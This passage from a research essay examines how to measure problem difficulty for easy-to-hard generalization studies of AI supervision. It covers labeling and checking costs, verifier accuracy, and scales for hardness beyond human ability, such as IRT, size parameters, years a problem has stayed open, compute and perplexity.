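where the gain is the change from zero-shot accuracy and *b*₁ is the effect of the difficulty gap when length and topic stay the same. If the difficulty and length gaps have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the estimate of *b*₁ grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − *r*²). This is 1.5 for a correlation of 0.56 and 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9, so the experimenter would need about five times as much data in the second case. Regression can also remove too much. If a problem is hard because it takes many steps to describe and solve, removing the effect of length removes part of the difficulty.

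Programs can generate families of problems that share a topic, format and wording and have few wrong answer keys. Vendrow and colleagues found no flawed questions in two of three generated logic sets and nine out of 200 in the third. But generated problems are poor stand-ins for problems that people can't label, and they can differ from one another in unexpected ways. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar generated problems, it made this mistake 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number and less often when the answer had many divisors.

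Relabeling requires experts, who often disagree. Ansari and colleagues collected 446 reviews of 250 questions from four physics benchmarks, and 29% of the questions with two reviewers needed a third to settle a disagreement. The reviewers also saw an AI's preliminary assessment, which may have influenced them. Vendrow and colleagues saved work by checking only questions that at least one model got wrong, but this misses any wrong answer key that matches every model's answer.

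Checking only a model's failures also biases its corrected score. GPT-5.6-Sol's average on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79% after Ansari and colleagues removed flawed questions, but they had looked for flaws only among the questions it failed. An experimenter who relabels the hard set should therefore also check the questions the model got right, and apply the same standard to the easy set.

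Hase and colleagues recommend avoiding contamination by using test sets that are private or newer than the model's training data. Such test sets take a lot of work to build. Chandra and colleagues needed problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature, and they asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon. Many contributors changed the parameters of a calculation from one of their own papers, which took one of them about a day. Some had used AI tools to find solutions, so the answers may have leaked before the test, and one solution appeared in print afterward. The problems are now public, so future models may train on them. The set also has only 50 problems. If half were classed as hard, a score near 50% on those 25 would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

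## Is a problem that is hard to solve also hard to supervise?

Hase and colleagues define easy and hard "in terms of human ability to correctly label the data". Most measures in use, such as step counts and pass rates, instead describe how hard a problem is to solve. A problem that is hard to solve is not always hard to supervise, because people can supervise a model without solving the problem themselves.

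### Solving, labeling, checking and comparing

One example of a problem is to find the two primes whose product is 8,051. Someone who tries dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on reaches the answer, 83 × 97, at the 23rd prime.

Labeling a problem from scratch takes the same work as solving it, but the labeler also has to be reliable. If one in 40 contestants solves an olympiad problem, the problem is solvable, but a researcher who hires a contestant at random to label it will almost certainly get a wrong label.

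Checking a proposed factorization takes a single multiplication, and comparing two can take even less work. If the choice is between 83 × 97 and 79 × 101, the last digits are enough, since 3 × 7 ends in 1 and 9 × 1 ends in 9. But a comparison provides less information, because if both answers are wrong, picking the better one doesn't produce a correct label.

### The best label for the money

Supervision difficulty, the chance that the best affordable label is wrong, depends on the budget. For a problem *x* and a budget *c*, it is

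*D*(*x*, *c*) = min *P*(wrong)

where the minimum covers every way of supervising *x* that costs no more than *c*. A larger budget can't increase *D*, because the researcher can always leave some of it unspent.

Label accuracy depends heavily on the budget for annotators. On a sample of 20 MATH problems, a student who disliked mathematics would have mislabeled 12 and an olympiad gold medalist two.

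This also removes an apparent contradiction in easy-to-hard studies, which need correct labels for problems that supposedly nobody can label. The studies assume that, at the budget available for training labels, *D* is low for the training problems and high for the test problems. The test labels can still be correct if somebody paid more for them. A split by school grade or pass rate fits this assumption only if *D* is higher for problems with higher grades or lower pass rates.

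GPQA is a set of science questions written by experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts got 66% of the questions wrong, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes per question. Experts who had or were working toward a PhD in the field got 35% wrong, or 26% after allowing for flaws found later.

Hiring more experts helps only on some questions. If three experts each have a 65% chance of being right and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right 72% of the time. On a question where each has only a 40% chance, that figure is 35%, so a majority vote is less accurate than a single expert.

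GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, is close to a split by supervision difficulty. It includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong, so the questions are hard for non-experts to supervise but fairly easy for experts. The experts' 100% score on the subset is a result of this selection, and new experts would probably do somewhat worse.

### Answers that are easy or hard to check

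| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to answer** | 7 × 49 | a forecast for 2040, a research plan |
| **Hard to answer** | the prime factors of a very large number, a new theorem with a proof in Lean | whether a million lines of complicated code are safe |

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 belongs in the lower left cell. Researchers had failed to settle the hypothesis for more than two decades, but a program has checked every step of the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match the original hypothesis, which is much less work than checking the proof themselves.

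Forecasts and research plans are "easy to answer" only in the sense that anyone can quickly write a plausible one. If a question has a single right answer, checking can't be much harder than solving, because anyone who can solve the problem can compare the answer with their own. When many answers are acceptable, checking can be much harder. A programmer who can write a sorting program in ten minutes might need days to work out whether someone else's tangled 10,000-line program always sorts correctly.

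### How far the comparison with NP goes

Computer science has an exact version of the lower left cell. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that a program can check quickly. In 3-SAT, the certificate is a list of values for the variables. A program can check the list clause by clause, but finding it may require a long search. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar case from convex optimization, where a second calculation can prove that no solution is better than the proposed one.

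The comparison helps predict where checking is worthwhile. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 language models as solvers and checkers on nine datasets. They measured a checker's usefulness by its gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Gains were larger on sudoku, 3-SAT, GSM8K and AIME problems than on MMLU, GPQA and common-sense questions, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. For example, a checker who doesn't already know that hafnium's atomic number is 72 can't tell from the number itself whether it is correct.

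Many answers have no short evidence that a supervisor could check. Even in 3-SAT, there is no known general way to give short evidence that no values satisfy all the clauses. A supervisor can't check a forecast until its date arrives, and may never have the evidence to judge a research plan, because nobody carries out the plans that were rejected.

The other weakness of the comparison is that a person or language model may accept a wrong conclusion because the argument for it is well written. A certificate can't mislead its checker this way, since a wrong list of values fails on some clause.

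### Does checking get harder as solving does?

Lu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation across datasets between how often models solved the problems and how well they checked answers.

Zhou and colleagues compared individual problems. They had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, 64 times each, and defined a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate. The same models then judged samples of right and wrong answers without seeing the answer key.

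As problems got harder, the checkers recognized fewer of the right answers, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend. They likely rejected more right answers because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare, and their own solution is more often wrong on a hard problem. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

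Using a stronger checker didn't help much. On mathematics problems with pass rates between 10% and 30%, accuracy leveled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. (This figure averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.)

How easily a checker catches a mistake depends heavily on which model made it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong answers from weak models tend to contain contradictions, while strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake. This is a concern for easy-to-hard studies, whose purpose is to learn how to supervise models stronger than the supervisor.

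Supervision can also get worse on hard problems when the checker doesn't. Suppose a share *a* of the proposed answers is right, and the checker accepts a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

If a checker accepts 90% of right answers (*t*) and 30% of wrong ones (*f*), and half of the proposed answers are right, then 75% of the accepted answers are right. If only 10% of the proposed answers are right, as might happen on harder problems, the figure falls to 25%. An experimenter who used accepted answers as labels would then have three times the share of wrong labels on the harder problems, even with the same *t* and *f*.

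*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. Three models wrote solutions to very hard, open-ended mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. Human annotators decided which steps were right. The share of steps the models judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This is a low standard, though, because a model that approved every step without checking would judge correctly exactly the steps it had got right, making the two shares equal.

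For problems with known answers, those that are harder to solve therefore also tend to be harder to check. The relationship is loose, and it is clearest in how well checkers recognize right answers. The evidence comes from models that were well behind the frontier by late 2026, and human checkers may make different mistakes. The relationship is also much weaker between kinds of task than within them, as the 3-SAT and hafnium examples show.

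### Judgment without fast feedback

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used LMCA, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, to test Claude Opus 5.5 that September.

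Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful.

Human time probably doesn't explain these results. A person can presumably score a written argument in far less than a week, yet the best models reportedly complete software tasks that take a person a week. The difference seems to be that a programmer, or an AI, can run the code and see whether it works.

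Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found a similar weakness in comparing answers. Experienced researchers scored AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a confident preference. Human researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's figure is about ten points, so it may have done little better than chance. Comparison is often the easiest form of supervision, but it was unreliable here, and human agreement would probably be lower if the benchmark included pairs on which the researchers were less confident.

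Models do much better when they get feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the outcome, and the model uses that to plan the next experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models are therefore not weak at every kind of research judgment.

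Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar difference in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. A study's design has to meet known standards of method, but it may take years to see how valuable a question was.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. *TASTE* uses experts' preferences as the answer key, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. A low score means that a model judges differently from experts, which is strong evidence of worse judgment only if the experts are usually right. Whether they are is hard to check, so the lack of feedback makes both the models' work and the measurement of it less reliable.

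### Measuring supervision directly

To split problems by supervision difficulty, an experimenter has to collect data about supervisors. The most direct method is to have several people label each problem under a fixed time limit and compare their labels with a key that took more time or expertise to produce. The errors give an estimate of *D* for that budget. Repeating this with a larger budget, such as an hour of an expert's time instead of ten minutes of a non-expert's, would show which problems become easy to supervise.

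As with a model's pass rate, a few labelers per problem are enough for group averages but not for sorting individual problems.

Disagreement between labelers puts a minimum on their error rate without needing an answer key. When two people give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on a share *d* of the questions, their average error rate must be at least *d*/2. Assuming each pair has a better proposal, the 23% disagreement in *TASTE* would mean an error rate of at least 11.5%, averaged across the researchers and the benchmark's labels. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, because labelers can make the same mistakes.

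How hard an answer is to check needs to be measured separately from how hard the problem is to solve. An experimenter could show people a mix of right and wrong answers, including wrong ones from strong models, and record how long they take, how many right answers they accept and how many wrong ones they reject. A single accuracy figure would hide the pattern Zhou and colleagues found, in which difficulty mainly affected the recognition of right answers.

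With these records, an experimenter could pick two groups of test problems that models solve equally often, one that people check reliably and one that they don't. The experimenter would then train one model on easy problems and test it on both groups. If the Supervision Gap Recovered were high on the first group and low on the second, results from problems with easily checked answers would be a poor guide to how well easy training data works on problems people can't supervise.

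## How can hardness be defined for problems no human can solve?

Easy-to-hard studies test models on problems that people have labeled, so Hase and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for problems where almost no amount of human effort would produce reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific questions. To estimate how far such questions are from the training problems, an experimenter needs a difficulty measure that still works above the human ceiling, the difficulty above which no person can solve a problem, or none can judge an answer.

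### Three ceilings

A problem can be beyond people because nobody has solved it, because nobody could solve it, or because nobody can judge an answer.

We can check the record to see whether anyone has solved a problem. Until November 2026, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. But some problems are unsolved only because nobody has tried them. For example, nobody has added most pairs of 50-digit numbers, though any patient pupil could add any given pair.

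Whether anyone *could* solve a problem depends on the time, tools and methods available. Suppose someone without a computer has to factor a 20-digit number that is the product of two ten-digit primes. Dividing by one prime after another could take up to 455 million divisions, or about 144 years at ten seconds each. Pollard's rho, a method from 1975, needs only around 100,000 steps. Each step takes longer, but a persistent person might finish in a few years. A computer needs less than a second. Because someone may find a better method, neither people's past failures nor an AI's success can prove that a problem is beyond people.

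If nobody can judge an answer, supervision difficulty stays high however large the budget. One example is the million lines of complicated code that no reviewer could declare safe. A problem can be above one of the other ceilings even if people can judge its answers. For instance, no person can play chess as well as the best engines, but any beginner can recognize checkmate.

### Extrapolated human time

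According to ErnestScribbler, a task that nobody has completed has no measured human time, so METR used a rough estimate for such tasks. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to extend METR's task suite beyond its longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. They add that if the relation between human time and difficulty for AIs stopped being linear on longer tasks, checks on a linear model wouldn't detect it.

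*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses models' results to estimate how long a task would take a human. On METR's tasks, each additional unit of difficulty on the *BRIDGE* scale multiplies human time by about 2.26. A modest error in this factor becomes a large error in the estimate for problems far harder than those in the data. A problem ten units above a one-hour task would take 2.26¹⁰, or about 3,500 hours, which is 1.7 years of full-time work. If the true factor for such hard problems were 2, it would take half a year, and if it were 2.5, almost five years.

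Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. If models' ability, measured in log-odds, rises at a constant rate over time, and the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, then the logarithm of human time must rise linearly with ability. But both trends come from tasks short enough for people to time or estimate, so they are weak evidence about problems that would take people decades.

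A human time of 400 years also has no clear meaning. Nobody can work for 400 years, and 400 people working for one year might not get as far, because they would have less chance to build on earlier results.

### A scale carried upward by AI solvers

Item response theory (IRT) can rank problems that every person fails, as long as some AIs solve them. Suppose an AI is six logits more able than a typical expert, judging by problems both have attempted. The AI solves problem A on 73% of attempts and problem B on 27%. Under the Rasch model, their difficulties are 5 and 7 on a scale where the expert's ability is 0. The model predicts that the expert would solve A about once in 150 attempts and B about once in 1,100, though nobody is likely to test these predictions.

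Chess shows how uncertain such a scale can be. The best human players have Elo ratings of roughly 2,850, and the best engines have ratings of roughly 3,600 on engine rating lists. With a gap of 750 points, the person's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(750/400)) = 1.3%

A draw counts as half a point, so the person could reach this score with 26 draws and no wins in 1,000 games.

However, the two ratings come from separate pools, because people mostly play other people and engines play other engines. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines, but it would lower the person's expected score to 0.4%. Subtracting 200 points would raise it to 4%. Only games between people and engines can show which expected score is right, and the strongest players now rarely play serious games against the best engines unless the engine gives them a head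 start.

Engines set to play below full strength could connect the human and engine pools. The best people would play the weakened engines, which would play slightly stronger ones, and so on up to the strongest engines. Each link would add some error, and a weakened engine may not make the same kinds of mistakes as a person.

The method also assumes that a single dimension orders problems for both people and AIs. In a chess "fortress", the weaker side sets up a defense that the stronger side can't break. Strong players often see this immediately, while engines have traditionally overestimated the stronger side's chances. If people find fortresses easier than some tactical puzzles and engines find them harder, no single set of difficulty ratings fits both groups. Experimenters can look for such reversals by comparing the two groups' results, but only on problems that some people can solve.

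The scale also can't reliably measure the difficulty of problems that no AI has solved. Liu and colleagues left out cybersecurity challenges that no model had solved because difficulty estimates for them would be unreliable. On FrontierMath Erdős, where only one of five AI systems solved anything, nearly all of the 68 open problems would be rated equally difficult.

### Larger problems from the same generator

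A size parameter, such as the number of digits in a number to be factored, can still define hardness for problems no human can solve, and it requires no new data. A program can make a factoring problem by picking two primes and multiplying them. Because the primes are chosen first, the experimenter has the correct answer however many digits the product has, even if no person could factor it by hand.

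Unlike the other scales, this one lets an experimenter train a model on sizes that people can handle, then test it on sizes just below and just above the point where people start to fail. If the model's accuracy changes smoothly across that point, the human limit is probably not a special boundary for the model on that kind of problem.

But larger problems aren't always harder, as the River Crossing puzzles showed, and sizes can't be compared across families of problems. For example, it isn't obvious how to tell whether factoring a 60-digit number is harder than solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The answers to these problems are also easy to check, so the results may not carry over to problems whose answers people can't judge.

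### A stand-in for the human ceiling

An experimenter can instead use the limit of weaker solvers' ability as a stand-in for the limit of human ability. Hase and colleagues used small language models as the weaker solvers, and GPQA contains questions that skilled non-experts usually cannot answer. Stronger models or experts can supply the answers, so the experimenter can still measure how well easy training data works.

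Using a lower level of human ability, such as that of non-experts, to stand in for the human limit has a weakness, because people above that level have already written about the problems. For example, a language model tested on chemistry questions that non-experts can't answer may already have been trained on textbooks by chemists. Training it on easy questions may then work well on the hard ones because it draws out what the chemists knew. No such text exists for a problem that nobody has solved.

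An experimenter could test whether this matters by using several stand-ins for the limit of human ability, such as the abilities of eighth graders, high-school graduates and college graduates, and measuring the SGR on problems above each ceiling. The difficulty gap between training and test problems would have to stay about the same. If the SGR fell as the ceiling rose and expert writing became scarcer, results from a low ceiling would probably be too optimistic about unsolved problems.

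### Years open and failed attempts

Mathematicians often treat how long a problem has been open as a sign of its difficulty, but this works only up to a point. Suppose they start with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and each year solve 10% of the remaining easy ones and 1% of the remaining hard ones. After 50 years, about 0.5% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones are still open, so about 99% of the open problems are hard. Another century adds almost no further evidence that an open problem is hard, because nearly all the easy ones are already solved.

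An open problem's age also includes years when nobody was working on it. The number of failed attempts would be a better measure of effort, but most mathematicians don't publish their failures. Both measures reflect the methods people used, and AI may make some of these problems much easier while leaving others as hard as before.

The problems that AI helped solve in late 2026 allow a rough test. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reports that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that on November 20 the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. His timeline for the work runs from October 6 to November 16, or 41 days.

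Three days after the announcement, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. A linear-time algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, and a deterministic one makes no random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the problem had been open for decades and that the three researchers credit an AI model, 6.2 Astra, with the main ideas.

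Age didn't predict the order in which these problems were solved. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had been open for more than two decades. The proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and then the spanning-tree algorithm. Age also didn't predict which of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each, were solved first. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) counts three of them as solved, including the Riemann hypothesis. The four that remain are all younger than the Riemann hypothesis.

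The evidence on effort is harder to interpret. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and a prose version ran past 250,000 pages. The spanning-tree result fits in a research paper, so the older problem had a far longer solution. But this is a single comparison, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof massively. Its length may reflect the first approach that worked more than the problem's difficulty. A fair comparison would also need to include the compute used for each result, including failed attempts.

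People also don't choose problems for AI at random. A famous problem attracts more effort, so it could be solved sooner than an obscure problem of the same difficulty. And looking only at solved problems leaves out those AI has failed to solve. A better test would be to choose a list of open problems in advance, use the same amount of computation on each, and check whether the older ones took longer to solve. FrontierMath Erdős could serve as such a list once AI systems have solved more than a few of its problems.

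### Machine-checked proofs as labels

Machine-checked proofs provide reliable labels for problems that no person has solved. A small program called a kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules. Maier reports that four kernels written independently of Lean's own also accepted the Riemann proof. People still had to check the formal statement. However, it was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, and experts had read the definitions.

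Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from beginning to end, so whether people can judge it depends on the tools they are allowed to use. They can judge it with a kernel but not by reading it.

A proof assistant's kernel can check any formal proof without an answer key, so an experimenter could train a model on easy theorems, test it on open problems and count how many it proves. The SGR would be harder to calculate because it also requires a second model trained on problems like those in the test, and few open problems have solutions to train on. If no version of the model proved anything, the SGR would be undefined (0/0). More published proofs would add hard training data, but models could also memorize them.

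This approach requires a formal statement of what counts as a correct answer. It can show that a program meets an exact specification, but not that the specification covers everything people mean by "safe". It also can't show that a research plan is worthwhile.

### Computation

The last candidate is the amount of computation that the best current solver needs. If one attempt takes *c* units of computation and succeeds with probability *p*, a solution takes *c*/*p* units on average. A problem that an AI solves on half of its attempts therefore takes an average of 2*c*, and one that it solves on 1% of attempts takes 100*c*, or 50 times as much.

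For an unsolved problem, the experimenter knows only how much computation has failed to solve it. If 1,000 independent attempts have all failed, the success rate per attempt is probably below 0.3%, so the solver would probably need more than about 330 attempts on average to succeed. The true average could be 1,000 attempts or a trillion, or the solver might never succeed.

The computing time a problem takes also depends heavily on the program. 新智元 reports that one kernel, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds to check the Riemann proof, while another, con-leche, checked the same proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Nanoda took 8.5 times as long on a task that requires no discovery. A better solver can change the computing time for every problem, and may reduce it much more for some than for others. An experimenter therefore has to record which solver produced each figure and avoid comparing figures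 from different solvers.

### How the scales compare

| Scale | Needs human data | Works before a solution exists | Comparable across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated human time | Yes, from shorter tasks | Yes, as an estimate | The unit is, but equal times can mean different difficulty for an AI |
| Latent scale from AI solvers | Only to connect it to human ability | Only if some AI's attempts succeed | Only if the same solvers attempt problems from each domain and one dimension fits them |
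| Size parameter | No | Yes | No |
| Stand-in ceiling | Yes, unless weak models replace people | No, it needs known answers | Only if the same stand-ins attempt each domain |
| Years open and failed attempts | Yes, from the historical record | Yes | Poorly, because fields differ in age and in how many people work in them |
| Computation | No | Only as a rough lower limit | Only for the same solver |

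None of the scales meets all three conditions of needing no human data, working before a solution exists and being comparable across domains. The most practical options for an experiment today are a size parameter to go beyond what people can solve and a stand-in ceiling to imitate unreliable supervision.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for models

Perplexity looks like a promising basis for a scale that extends beyond human ability, because a model could in principle keep getting better at predicting text after it surpasses people. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2.

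In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The idea came from their chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should use perplexity to compare their models, and had published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

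Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December. Kaplan published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning if used as a limit. Loss is measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

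In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that perplexity also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 182, their average losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5. The second model looks better only because its tokens are shorter.

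Even a perfect version of this measure would rate models rather than problems. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. An experimenter could try to measure each problem's difficulty by the perplexity at which models begin to solve it. But if o3 solves a problem that GPT-4o can't, their nearly equal losses don't explain the difference. A problem that no model has solved would also have no recorded perplexity.
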